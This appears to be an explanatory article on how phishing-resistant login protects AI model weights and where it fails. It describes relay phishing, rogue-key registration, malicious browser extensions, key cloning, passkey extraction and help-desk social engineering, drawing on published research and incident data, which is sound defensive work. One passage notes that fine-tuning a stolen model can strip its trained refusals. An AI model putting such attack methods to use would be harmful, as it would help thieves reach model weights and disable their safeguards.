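# What phishing-resistant login cannot stop in protecting AI model weights

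## How phishing-resistant login works and where it stands on the way to model weights

Phishing-resistant login methods use a cryptographic key instead of a password or code. The key is stored in a small device, or in the user's phone or laptop, and works only with the genuine site, so an attacker can't collect anything reusable with a fake page. The main standard is FIDO2, which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, developed with the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body. At a company that trains large AI models, staff accounts are one route to the model weights, its most valuable files, and login is the first check on that route.

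### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts over and over until a model's output is good. The finished weights hold everything the model can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND describes them as the combined result of all the expensive ingredients: computing power, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

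A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot recall a copy of its model weights. The thief can run the model on other servers, where the company cannot monitor its use or close an abuser's account. The refusals trained into the model don't help much either. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), research has shown that further training on relatively few examples can remove them while leaving the model's capabilities intact. Anyone with a copy can then share the modified model.

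RAND knew of at least one model, and arguably a second, that had leaked irretrievably while it was among the best available, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak doesn't have to involve a break-in, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

The defender has some advantages. The weights of a leading model can run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and most people who use them at work don't need to read the whole file. A company can also keep them on a few central servers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast this with research know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can therefore limit the number of ways to reach the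 weights and put checks on each one.

### From the laptop to the weights

Companies arrange their systems differently, but a common route through a cloud-based company goes like this. An engineer opens a laptop and goes to an internal tool, say the dashboard that tracks a training run. The dashboard keeps no passwords of its own. It sends the browser to the identity provider, the service that checks logins for the whole company and vouches for people to other systems. Here the engineer touches a security key. **This is the one point on the route at which the key acts.**

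The identity provider sends the browser back with a signed statement of who has logged in, and the dashboard accepts it. The code repository and the cloud platform trust the same provider, so one login opens them all, an arrangement called single sign-on. It spares people dozens of passwords but concentrates the risk. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of web authentication, describe such schemes as inherently a single point of failure.

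Next, the dashboard needs to recognise the engineer without asking for the key at every click. It issues a session token, usually a cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, allows cookies as short-term secrets for maintaining a session but not as a means of authentication. In practice, though, the system treats whoever presents an ordinary cookie as the engineer until the session ends.

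To reach the weights, the engineer then takes on a cloud role, a named set of permissions such as "read the files of this project". The cloud platform checks the identity provider's statement and issues temporary credentials for the role. The engineer uses these to send commands to the storage system, which stores the weights as files, or to the training cluster, the group of machines that produces them. The storage system checks the credentials and their permissions without involving the security key. The cluster's own machines also read and write weights continuously, using machine credentials, which are keys or tokens that give software access without a person logging in.

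### Why passwords, codes and prompts fall to a relay

Attackers have long targeted logins because they were easy to compromise. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 892,494 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025, a figure that *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) takes as its starting point.

Older phishing pages collected passwords for later use, so they failed when a site also required a second factor, such as a texted code. Relay phishing gets around the second factor. Rosendahl and Pereira, writing for Cisco's security research group Talos, describe an attack in which the victim follows a link to a fake login page that relays everything between the victim and the real site in real time. The fake page forwards the victim's password, the real site's request for a second factor, and the victim's response.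 The real site then issues a session token to the attacker's machine. The attacker keeps the token and no longer needs the password.

It makes little difference which ordinary second factor the company has chosen:

- A code from an app may change every thirty seconds or so, but a relay needs only a moment. NIST's rule that a site must accept each code only once doesn't help, because the attacker's use of the code is the first one.
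- A code by text message has the same weakness and usually lives longer. NIST allows up to ten minutes. It also restricts the use of the telephone network for this purpose, and warns sites to look for signs such as a recently changed SIM card.
- A prompt on the phone ("Is this you?") invites a tired person to tap yes. NIST no longer accepts prompts that merely ask the user to compare two numbers and approve, because attackers have sent request after request until someone gave in. Making the user carry a number from one screen to the other is better against that trick, but a relay can copy the number from the real page onto the fake one.

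According to NIST, nothing ties a manually entered login code to the session it was meant for. The code therefore works no matter who submits it. NIST defines phishing resistance as the protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid login responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Training staff to spot bad links may be worthwhile, but it doesn't meet that definition.

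### A WebAuthn login, step by step

WebAuthn is the part of FIDO2 that runs in the browser, and W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is its current specification. Before the first login, the user registers an authenticator (a security key, phone or computer component) with the site. The authenticator makes a pair of keys for that site alone. It stores the private key with the site's domain name and gives the site the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Each login then runs as follows.

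1. The site's server generates a random challenge, which should be at least 16 bytes long, and sends it to the browser. Because each login has a fresh challenge, a recorded signature from yesterday is useless today.
2. The page names the domain whose key it wants. The browser compares this name with the address from which it actually loaded the page. A page at login.example.com may ask for a key belonging to login.example.com or to example.com, but not for one belonging to m.login.example.com, and not for one belonging to "com" as a whole. If the names don't fit, the browser stops with an error. (There is an exception for related addresses that the owner of the named domain has approved.)
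3. The browser writes the challenge and the page's true address into a short record. It computes a hash of the record, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and passes the hash and the domain name to the authenticator.
4. The authenticator looks for a key registered to that domain, waits for a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint, and signs.
5. The server checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the address and the domain are its own, and that the signature fits the public key on file.
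6. The server logs the user in. The specification leaves the form of this to the site: it can "return a success page, set authentication cookies, etc."

In symbols, the signature in step 4 is

$$s = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(A \,\|\, \text{SHA-256}(C)\big)$$

where $k$ is the private key, $C$ is the browser's record with the challenge and the address, and $A$ is the authenticator's own data, which includes a hash of the domain name and a mark that the user was present. The sign $\|$ means that the authenticator joins the two pieces end to end. Nobody can swap the address or the challenge afterwards without spoiling $s$.

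Suppose an attacker registers login.examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and puts up a perfect copy of the company's login page. The engineer follows a link there and suspects nothing. The fake site opens a login at the real site and receives a genuine challenge, as in any relay, but it cannot get a response that the real site will accept. If it requests the example.com key, the engineer's browser returns an error because the page came from examp1e.com, and the request never reaches the authenticator. If it requests a key for its own domain, the browser allows the request, but the authenticator holds no such key. Even if the attacker persuaded the engineer to register one, its signatures would not match the public key on file at the real site. If a faulty authenticator did sign with the right key, the signed record would still contain the wrong address, which W3C requires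 the server to check for as a second layer of protection.

The engineer has been fooled completely, and the attacker still has nothing to send on. There were no digits to read out.

A security key's resistance to phishing does not automatically extend to the whole account. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe a fake page that shows a message saying passkey login is out of order and asks for the password instead. They class this attack as easy to carry out, and it works wherever the account still accepts a password on its own. A company that hands out security keys but leaves password login on has therefore gained much less protection than it may think. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds for the passkey login itself, since every attack they reviewed against it needed either a compromised device or an attacker close by.

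### Hardware keys, passkeys and smart cards

All the authenticators that pass this test keep a private key away from the fake site. They differ in where they store the key and whether anyone can copy it.

A hardware security key is a separate device that plugs into a USB port or connects to a phone at close range. It generates the private key inside its own chip and is built so that software on the laptop cannot read the key. A passkey bound to one device can offer the same protection by using a chip inside the laptop or phone. NIST calls such keys non-exportable and requires them at its highest assurance level.

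Most consumer passkeys are synchronised. Apple, Google or a password manager copies the private key, in encrypted form, to the user's other devices, so that losing a phone doesn't lock the user out. These passkeys resist fake sites as well as hardware keys do, but synchronisation gives attackers another way to get the private key. Blessing and colleagues point out that a synchronised passkey is only as secure as the cloud account behind it, and Rosendahl and Pereira warn that an attacker who registers a new device in the victim's name could obtain a copy. NIST allows synchronised passkeys only up to its middle assurance level. They are a problem for an AI company when an engineer's work passkey ends up in a personal cloud account that the company doesn't control.

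The company can prevent this. According to W3C, the authenticator permanently marks each passkey at creation to show the server whether that passkey can be backed up. At registration the server can also request attestation, a signed statement of the authenticator's type. In W3C's workplace example, the employer mails the employee a security key with a device-bound passkey already on it.

Certificate-based smart cards, such as the US government's PIV and CAC cards, are older than FIDO2. They tie the login to the individual encrypted connection, whereas WebAuthn ties it to the site's name. The card's signature covers messages that are unique to the connection between the user's computer and the server. A relay has one connection to the victim and another to the real site, so a signature made for the first fails on the second. NIST considers this method more secure than WebAuthn's because it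 holds even against an impostor who has obtained a certificate in the real site's name. Both meet NIST's requirements for phishing resistance.

### Four routes around the key

None of these authenticators protects the later steps on the route to the weights, or routes that start somewhere other than the login. Malware on an engineer's laptop can wait for a genuine login and then steal the session token or work inside the open session, because FIDO2, as Rosendahl and Pereira note, does not change the session mechanism. An attacker who controls the identity provider, or has stolen its signing key, can forge proof of a login that never took place. A supplier may have software running inside the company, or its own access path, that bypasses the employees' login page. An insider with valid access can log in normally.

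## What the protocol guarantees, and laboratory attacks that break its assumptions

The protection against fake sites depends on three conditions: the user's computer and browser run the software they are supposed to run, the authenticator keeps its private key secret, and the genuine site performs its checks. If all three hold, only someone who holds the key can log in to that site. Cryptographers have proved versions of this statement. Most published attacks make one of the conditions false rather than refute the proofs.

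### What cryptographers have proved

FIDO2 combines WebAuthn with the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), which covers the exchange between the browser and the authenticator, including the PIN that unlocks a security key. In *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2*, Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues (2020) gave the first security proof covering both protocols. They confirmed that WebAuthn authenticates securely, but they could prove CTAP secure only "in a weak sense" and found several design flaws in it.

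Bindel, Cremers and Zhao, in *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*, extended the proofs to later versions of both halves. The property they wanted is that a site accepts a login response only if it came from one particular session of an honest authenticator, meaning one that follows the protocol. In symbols:

$$\Pr\big[\text{the site accepts, but no unique honest authenticator session matches}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

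Here $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small as long as nobody can forge the signatures. Two sessions match when the site and the authenticator hold the same identifier, which they derive from the site's name, the key's identifier, a counter and the browser's record of the challenge. The attacker in this model is strong, because nothing protects the messages between site, browser and authenticator during a login.

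For registration, however, Bindel and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with any message. They also assume that users always confirm when the authenticator prompts them, so the model doesn't account for why a person touches the key.

Malware can exploit the assumption about registration through what *Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2025) calls rogue key attacks. A simple program without administrator rights waits until the user registers a new security key. It then intercepts the last message from the key to the browser and replaces the user's public key with the attacker's. The browser, which the malware has not modified, passes the wrong key on to the site. It cannot detect the swap because CTAP has no cryptographic protection for that message.

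These attacks are possible despite proofs of security because they break assumptions in the proofs. One early proof assumed that every authenticator had its own attestation key, already on file with the site. In practice, manufacturers put the same attestation key into batches of at least 100,000 devices so that sites can't use it to track people, and an attacker can buy a device from the same batch. A later proof assumed that the attacker only listens during registration. As a small repair, Barbosa and colleagues propose adding an authentication code to each message from the authenticator to the browser, and they prove that this stops rogue key attacks. They have sent their findings to the FIDO Alliance.

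They also note in a footnote to their 2025 paper that FIDO2 guarantees that the authenticator used at login is the one used at registration, but not that the login runs through the user's own browser. So an engineer can touch a genuine key, which makes a genuine signature, and the session can still open on someone else's machine. The browser is supposed to prevent this, but the FIDO Alliance's documents are unclear about how far to trust it. According to *CTRAPS* (2024), the alliance's threat model implicitly assumes that the browser or app is trustworthy, but also lists an attacker running code there as a threat.

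The proofs cover the login only until the site accepts it, so they leave out the session token and whatever the person does next. In a company with single sign-on, the "site" in the proofs is the identity provider, whose login functions NIST treats much like those of any other service that checks a login. The proofs also leave out the signed statements the identity provider then sends to other systems.

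### Threats and levels in NIST's guidelines

The US guidelines describe a similar limit without the mathematics. NIST lists sixteen kinds of threat to authenticators and recommends phishing resistance against only one, phishing (together with pharming, which sends people to a false site by tampering with their network). Other features of a good security key protect against some of the other threats. For instance, its random keys defeat guessing, and its chip makes copying hard.

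NIST describes malicious code on a compromised computer that lets a remote attacker use a connected authenticator without the owner's consent. Its countermeasure is a hardware authenticator that requires a physical action, such as pressing a button, which malware cannot do. The attacker can still wait for the owner to press the button, or give the owner a reason to press it.

NIST says that when users collude with an attacker, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". It also warns that hijacking a session after login can have a similar impact to attacking the login.

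NIST's three assurance levels grade how much confidence a login deserves. According to the login vendor WWPass's summary of the 2025 revision, a site at the middle level must offer a phishing-resistant option, but users may choose something else. At the highest level phishing resistance is compulsory, and the user has to show intent, normally with a touch. Keys at this level must also be non-exportable, a rule that replaced an earlier demand for a hardware-based authenticator, according to NIST's *Change Log*. The test is now whether anyone can copy the key. These rules cover only the login and the authenticator, so an engineer can log in at the highest level from an infected laptop.

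### When the site skips a check

A fresh challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old signature only if the site keeps a record of the challenges it has issued and refuses old ones. According to *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks* (Grafnetter, 2026), W3C's specification requires a site to perform 25 steps when it verifies a login, but leaves several defences against replay entirely to the site.

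Grafnetter, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, found that Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, failed to enforce its protections against replay. Windows 11 also wrote complete signed login responses into an event log, including those made with YubiKeys (a common brand of security key) and with Windows Hello, the authenticator built into Windows. Ordinary accounts with access to the machine could read that log, even over the network. An attacker could therefore copy a signed response from the log and replay it to log in as a privileged user, even where the company's policy required phishing-resistant login. The private key never left the authenticator, and popular detection products didn't detect the attack.

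The two flaws were in Microsoft's products, not the protocol, and at least one has been fixed. *Pass-the-Passkey Bypasses MFA Without Breaking FIDO2*, a blog post, reports that the July 2026 Windows updates made the logged signatures unusable and that SpecterOps considers the full attack chain broken. As of August 10, SpecterOps had not retested how Entra handles challenges, though Microsoft said it had applied mitigations. Still, Grafnetter points out that Microsoft helped write the standard, and he expects testers to find many more sites that verify passkeys incorrectly, which a company can't prevent by buying better keys.

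The same research also shows that requiring a physical touch protects less than it seems to. Malware on a Windows machine can start a login, which makes Windows show the user a real passkey prompt. A flaw that Microsoft had not fixed when Grafnetter published lets the malware make the prompt appear to come from a trusted program, and the malware can repeat the prompt until the user approves it. Some of the attacks also work from a remote machine the victim has connected to. A researcher who spends the day logged in to shared servers might well see nothing odd about another prompt.

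### Two attacks built in Kiel

Berladskyy and Aßmuth, of Kiel University of Applied Sciences, surveyed attacks on passkeys and built two themselves. They take the cryptography as sound and look at the user's side. Their attacker can put malware on the victim's device, redirect traffic on the local network and send phishing links. They rated each attack for the effort it needs:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Rating |
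|---|---|---|
| Extract an existing private key | Malware or local access, and a way past the key's protection | Hard to practically impossible |
| Sit between browser and authenticator and log in as the victim | Malware, and a user who is present | Hard |
| Swap in the attacker's key while the victim registers a passkey | Malware | Hard |
| Install an authenticator that generates known keys | Malware | Medium to hard |
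| Imitate the real site through an altered certificate store | Prior access to the device, and a place on the same network | Medium to hard |
| Hijack a login by QR code and Bluetooth | A fake page, and physical closeness | Medium |
| Phish a password, then register the attacker's own passkey | An account that still accepts a password alone | Easy |

The easy attack works from any distance because it does not target the passkey login. It also survives a password change, since the attacker's passkey stays valid. Berladskyy and Aßmuth found no long-range attack on the passkey login itself that worked without first compromising the victim's system.

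To build the authenticator with known keys, the researchers altered KeePassXC, an open-source password manager that can also store passkeys. KeePassXC normally generates a new random key pair for each registration, but the altered version always used a pair they had made beforehand. They replaced the original program on the victim's computer with this version, and the victim then registered a passkey for a Google account. The attacker could log in as well because they already had the private key. The method was crude because the victim could have only one passkey per site, though generating keys with a predictable formula would remove that limit. The attack doesn't work against passkeys that existed before the infection. It also wouldn't get past a company that requires attestation, because altered software cannot prove that it is an approved hardware key.

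The spoofed site required more setup. A browser verifies a site's address partly by checking its certificate, which must come from an authority on the browser's list. Berladskyy and Aßmuth added their own authority to the list on the victim's machine and issued themselves a certificate for linear.app, a real service on which they had test accounts. They then redirected the victim's linear.app traffic to their own server from the victim's local network. The browser loaded the fake page under the real address, so its check of the domain name passed.

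From there the attack worked like an ordinary relay, except that when the victim approved the login, the authenticator signed a record containing the correct domain and address. The attacker submitted the result with the victim's user identifier. Because everything in the signed record was correct, the server accepted it and logged the attacker in.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible and what must be in place beforehand, but not how often it happens. The experimenters owned both machines, knew which site the victim would visit and carried out every step by hand. Their fake page showed only a passkey option and did not copy the site's design. Outside the laboratory, the attack would fail on a network with defences against this kind of redirection. An attacker with enough control to alter the list of authorities can often more easily steal the session token instead, which may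 be a better reason to expect the attack to be rare than its difficulty.

### A second key registered during a live session

A stolen session token is useful to a thief only until it expires. In *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, Yadav and Seamons (2023) looked for an attack that would last longer. Their attacker controls a browser extension, a small add-on program such as an ad blocker or spell checker. Many extensions can read and change the pages a browser shows, including the WebAuthn messages that pass through them.

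The victim logs in normally with a security key. While the session is open, the extension sends the site a background request to add another key to the account, and the attacker's own key completes the registration. The victim doesn't have to touch anything, and the original key still works. The attacker can then log in from another computer at any time until somebody finds and removes the extra key.

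Whether this succeeds depends on what the site requires before it adds a key. Yadav and Seamons examined ten popular services, including Facebook, GitHub, Dropbox and Cloudflare. Four required no fresh authentication, and five required only the password, which malware can capture. Twitter allowed only one key per account, which prevented this attack but also ruled out a backup key. None of the ten required the user to touch the key already registered, although that would have stopped a silent registration.

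Six of the ten services sent no notice when someone added a key. The other four sent an email that did not identify the new key or give the number of keys on the account.

The researchers tested whether users would notice the attack. In one variant, the extension adds its key just as the victim registers a legitimate one, so two identical emails arrive seconds apart. The researchers showed such an inbox to 80 people online, who were told that half the participants' accounts had some malicious activity. Nobody identified the attack. Five people saw that there were two emails but did not find this suspicious. In a laboratory study with 20 technically proficient participants, the extra key appeared on the account's settings page under the name "admin". Three participants noticed it, even though the task was to check that page.

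In another test from the same study, the extension started a login to the bank Chase while participants were logging in to GitHub, so they had to touch the key twice. The browser correctly named chase.com in its first prompt. Of the 19 people who completed the task, one noticed the name at the time and touched the key anyway. Two more noticed it when they repeated the task after being asked whether they had seen anything unusual. Most of those who mentioned the second touch blamed a bad tap or a glitch. The touch therefore confirms that a person was there but is poor evidence that they meant to log in to that particular site.

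Yadav and Seamons also looked for the attacks in the wild, which laboratory studies of FIDO2 usually don't do. They calculated that 47% of the extensions in Chrome's store had permissions sufficient for most of their attacks. They then downloaded 152,526 extensions in September 2022, picked out 155 that looked capable of interfering with passkeys and ran them against a test server. None attacked it, which is decent evidence that the technique wasn't common in public extensions at the time. It provides little evidence about an extension that someone builds for a single company's staff and never puts in the store.

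The counts for the ten services are several years old, and some may have changed their practice since. Researchers have continued to study the underlying weakness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported new work by the security company SquareX on attacking passkeys through the browser, and Grafnetter still lists malicious extensions among the threats that can defeat the address check. The key maker Yubico and Firefox thanked Yadav and Seamons for sending their results, but the attacks fell outside the current threat model.

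### Copying a hardware key

None of the attacks described so far extracts the private key from the security key. Doing so is possible but requires physical access to the device. The security firm NinjaLab cloned a Google Titan key by measuring physical traces of the chip's calculations, a method called a side-channel attack. According to Yadav and Seamons, this took about ten hours with the device, $12,000 of equipment and specialised expertise. In 2024 NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack that extracted private keys from the widely used YubiKey 5 series through a flaw in the chip maker's cryptographic software. It also required physical access and laboratory equipment.

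Attacks on weaker chips can cost much less. Yadav and Seamons cite one that extracted the firmware from one model of chip by briefly disturbing its voltage, using a setup that cost about €5.

FIDO2 has an alarm for clones. The authenticator counts its logins and reports the count each time, and the site stores the latest value. If a clone has been in use, the owner's key will sooner or later report a number lower than the site expects. But an attacker who has the key in hand can get around this. Suppose that the site and the key both stand at $x$. The attacker clones the key, then sends the original $y$ dummy requests, which move its counter to $x + y$. The clone can now log in $n$ times, and the site will see nothing wrong at the owner's next login as long as

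$$x + n < x + y$$

Even when a service detects a possible clone, users may not understand the warning. Most of the ten services showed a generic error, such as a message that the login had failed. In the laboratory, none of the 20 participants suspected a clone. Nine tried again and got in, because the failed attempt had moved the counter forward. The rest said they would use a text message or another recovery method and register the key again.

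Cloning a key is far too slow for a gang that wants thousands of accounts. It is more practical for an attacker who wants one engineer's access to model weights. For that attacker, the $12,000 cost is trivial, and the hard part is taking the key and returning it before its owner notices.

### Extracting synchronised passkeys

An attacker can attack synchronised passkeys without such a visit. Olshtein (2026), in *Pass the Passkey*, describes three attacks on passkeys that Google Password Manager stores for Chrome users on Windows. All three start with malware already on the victim's computer, and the malware needs only an ordinary user's rights.

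Google encrypts each account's passkeys under one master key and uses them only inside the cloud authenticator, an isolated service on its own servers. The computer keeps an encrypted copy of the master key that only this service can decrypt. To request a signature, the computer identifies itself with one of two other keys, both tied to its security chip. Chrome can use the identity key without any action from the user, but the verification key works only after the user enters a PIN or provides a fingerprint.

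In the simplest attack, the malware gets the chip to sign with the identity key, as Chrome would. The attacker sends the signature to the cloud authenticator with a login challenge from, say, a messaging service, and receives a valid response without the user doing anything. One bit in the response shows that nobody verified the user, so GitHub refused the login. eBay officially required verification but didn't check the bit, and let the attacker in until Olshtein, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the mistake and eBay fixed it.

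The "Silver" attack defeats that check as well. The malware makes Chrome treat the computer as unregistered, so the victim has to register it again. For convenience, Chrome doesn't create the new verification key until the victim next uses a passkey, and the attacker registers their own key before then. The cloud authenticator did not check whether the new key came from secure hardware. The attacker can then log in to any of the victim's passkey accounts from another machine, even with the victim's computer switched off, until someone removes or re-enrols the device.

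The "Golden" attack steals the passkeys themselves. When a computer re-registers, Chrome briefly holds the 32-byte master key unencrypted in memory. Malware that forces a re-registration can read the key and decrypt every synchronised passkey in the account, including any created later. Google has removed the master key from Chrome's logs, where it had also appeared, but not from memory. Google's current implementation has no way to replace the master key, so a stolen key still works after the theft is discovered.

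In April 2026, Berladskyy and Aßmuth judged it practically impossible to extract an existing private key, "especially on synchronized authenticators", because of the cloud storage. Olshtein published in August. Difficulty ratings in this field are informed opinions that can quickly become outdated. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Google Password Manager Attacks Can Hijack Synced Passkeys*, the researchers reported no exploitation in the wild, and it is unclear whether every attack path is closed.

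An attacker could also attack the provider, where a breach might expose many users' keys at once. Islam's *Detecting Compromise of Passkey Storage on the Cloud* presents CASPER, a system that lets websites detect logins made with passkeys stolen this way. Detection has been hard because synchronised passkeys commonly report the same counter value at every login, so websites don't get even the imperfect warning of cloning that hardware keys provide.

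An AI company can protect its work accounts from all three of Olshtein's attacks by accepting only device-bound keys at registration. This would not have protected them from the Windows and Entra ID flaws, which exposed signatures from hardware keys too.

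## Incident data on where attackers go when phishing stops working

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far. Records of real break-ins give good evidence that security keys stop phishing, and a rough idea of how intruders get in by other routes. They give much weaker evidence about whether the keys caused intruders to switch methods.

### Field results from 2017 to 2022

The best-known evidence comes from Google, which began requiring security keys for all its staff in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since then, among more than 85,000 employees. Google didn't say how many takeovers it had before the requirement, so outsiders can't work out how many the keys prevented. The count also excludes any takeovers Google missed.

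*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), by Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, had a better design. It covers more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack ordinary Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google demanded extra proof of identity, and the researchers measured how often each kind of proof kept the hijacker out. Google published these rates separately for bots trying leaked passwords, bulk phishing, and attacks on a chosen person.

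| Extra proof | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods stop bots. They differ little against bulk phishing but much more against attacks on a chosen victim. The weakest questions, such as where the user last signed in, stopped as few as 10% of the attempts that began with phishing.

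The perfect score for keys means that no user who relied only on security keys fell to targeted phishing during the study. People who chose a key in 2019 were probably more careful than average, so the score may partly reflect their caution. The study also covered only attempts to log in, so a session token stolen afterwards would not have counted as a failure of the key.

In the summer of 2022, one group of attackers used nearly the same trick on many companies, which lets us roughly compare how those companies fared. Employees received text messages that appeared to come from their own IT department, with a link to a fake login page. At Twilio, which sends texts and calls for other businesses, some employees entered their login details, and the attackers got into internal systems and accessed the data of 209 customers. The security company Group-IB later counted 9,931 compromised accounts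 at more than 130 organisations in the wider campaign.

The attackers also targeted Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites. At least 76 of its employees received the messages within a minute, and three typed their passwords into the fake page. The attackers obtained those passwords in real time, and the page then asked for a code from an app. Cloudflare's staff had no such codes because the company required security keys for every application, so the attackers could not log in.

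The two companies differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect. But Cloudflare's staff also fell for the phishing page, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that they were better at spotting fakes. Twilio later gave all its employees security keys.

According to Cloudflare, the fake page was set up to download a remote-control program to the victim's computer after collecting the code. No one at Cloudflare reached that step. If someone had installed the program, the attackers could have worked from that employee's machine, where the key offers much less protection.

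### How intruders got in during 2025

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates break-ins for paying clients and publishes how each one began, where it can tell. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers investigations from 2025. Exploits, meaning attacks through a known flaw in software, came first for the sixth year running. SecurityWeek reported the separate breakdown for break-ins to cloud systems, which looks very different:

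| How the break-in began | All investigations | Cloud investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | 14% |
| Third party | 5% | 17% |

The cloud column is probably the better guide for an AI company that keeps its weights in cloud storage. In cloud incidents, attackers got in through a person or a trusted partner far more often than through a software flaw. Across all investigations, another 10% began with access that a different group had already gained, often to pass on to a ransomware gang.

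Email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 17%, 14% and then 6% in Mandiant's figures. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% in the last year. Voice phishing, in which a live caller talks the victim through the attack, rose to second place.

The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the US telecoms company Verizon draws on a wider pool, combining Verizon's own cases with those of many contributors. It covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Security Point Break (2026) puts the pool at more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Exploited flaws were the entry point in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse fell to 13%.

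Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, a 60% rise in a year, while Mandiant's figure is 5%. Most of the gap comes from definitions. Mandiant counts only cases in which the attacker used one organisation's accounts or systems as a foothold to enter another. Since 2024, Verizon has counted third-party involvement much more broadly, including breaches through flaws in a vendor's software. One break-in can therefore appear under both exploited flaws and third parties, so the percentages for those two categories can't be added together.

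Microsoft's incident responders saw a different order. In its defence report for July 2024 to June 2025, Microsoft traced 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering, 18% to unpatched web systems and 12% to exposed remote services. In the latest edition, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) still says attackers heavily exploit people to get in, and lists phishing-resistant login and passkeys among the best safeguards.

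Mandiant and Verizon both ranked exploited flaws first, while Microsoft ranked phishing and social engineering first, and each may be right about its own cases. Microsoft found espionage behind only 4% of the attacks whose motive it knew, so its data is a weak basis for predicting how a state would go after model weights.

### What infostealers collect

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from a computer and sends them to a criminal. The data stolen from one infected computer is called a log, and criminals sell logs in bulk. Companies that monitor this trade also collect the logs, and two of their figures are widely cited.

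*2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026), by the security company Flare, reports 1.17 million infostealer logs from 2025 that contained both enterprise credentials and session cookies. Flare analysed 18.7 million logs and found credentials for a company's identity provider in 2.05 million of them, about one in nine. The 1.17 million are 57% of the logs with enterprise credentials and about 6% of all the logs.

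Flare says the logs contain session cookies, which "potentially" give attackers a way around a second factor, though retellings sometimes call these cookies "live". A cookie may have expired before anybody bought the log, or it may belong to a shopping site rather than the employer. SecurityBrief Asia also notes that the danger depends on the configuration and the nature of the session. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of infected computers that offered a way into a company without a login, and the real number could be much lower.

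The second figure, usually credited to Recorded Future, a company that tracks threats and stolen data, is that 31% of credentials stolen by malware came with active cookies. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* counts 276 million credentials indexed with cookies in 2025. If both figures describe the same collection, it would contain about 890 million credentials.

Recorded Future's 31% isn't comparable with Flare's 57%. Flare counts infected computers, Recorded Future counts credentials, and neither counts break-ins. One computer can supply dozens of credentials, so a person with eighty saved passwords counts eighty times as much in Recorded Future's data as a person with one.

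Some stolen credentials work without a human login. According to TechRound, the security company SpyCloud recovered 18.1 million exposed API keys and tokens in 2025. Software uses these to access payment, cloud and developer systems. SpyCloud also found 6.2 million credentials or cookies tied to AI tools, but these mostly reflect how many people now use such tools at work and are little evidence of access to anyone's model weights.

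### Five ways around the login

Attackers can get around a security key without malware. Every company needs a way to let in people who have lost their keys, issue new keys, and connect devices and apps that can't use keys. Each of these is another way into an account, and the key protects it only if the company has set it up that way.

When an engineer loses a security key, the help desk can remove it from the account and reset the login. An attacker can exploit this process by calling and claiming to be the engineer. Mandiant describes a group it tracks as UNC3944, which overlaps with Scattered Spider, impersonating employees to request password resets and changes to their second factor.

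In 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an August 2023 attack. According to the complaint, help-desk staff reset passwords and second factors for a caller without checking the caller's identity. Clorox put the damage at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility, saying Clorox hired it only for a narrow help-desk service. The alleged attack did not depend on a weak login, since the help desk can remove a security key from an account as easily as any other factor.

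**Registration of a new authenticator.** A login is only as strong as the check a person must pass to register an authenticator for it. In March 2022 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described a break-in by Russian state hackers at a non-governmental organisation. The hackers guessed the password of a long-idle account. The organisation's second-factor system had dropped the account for inactivity, but nobody had disabled the account itself. The system therefore let the hackers register their own device when they logged in.

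Security keys would not have changed the result, because the hackers could have registered one of their own.

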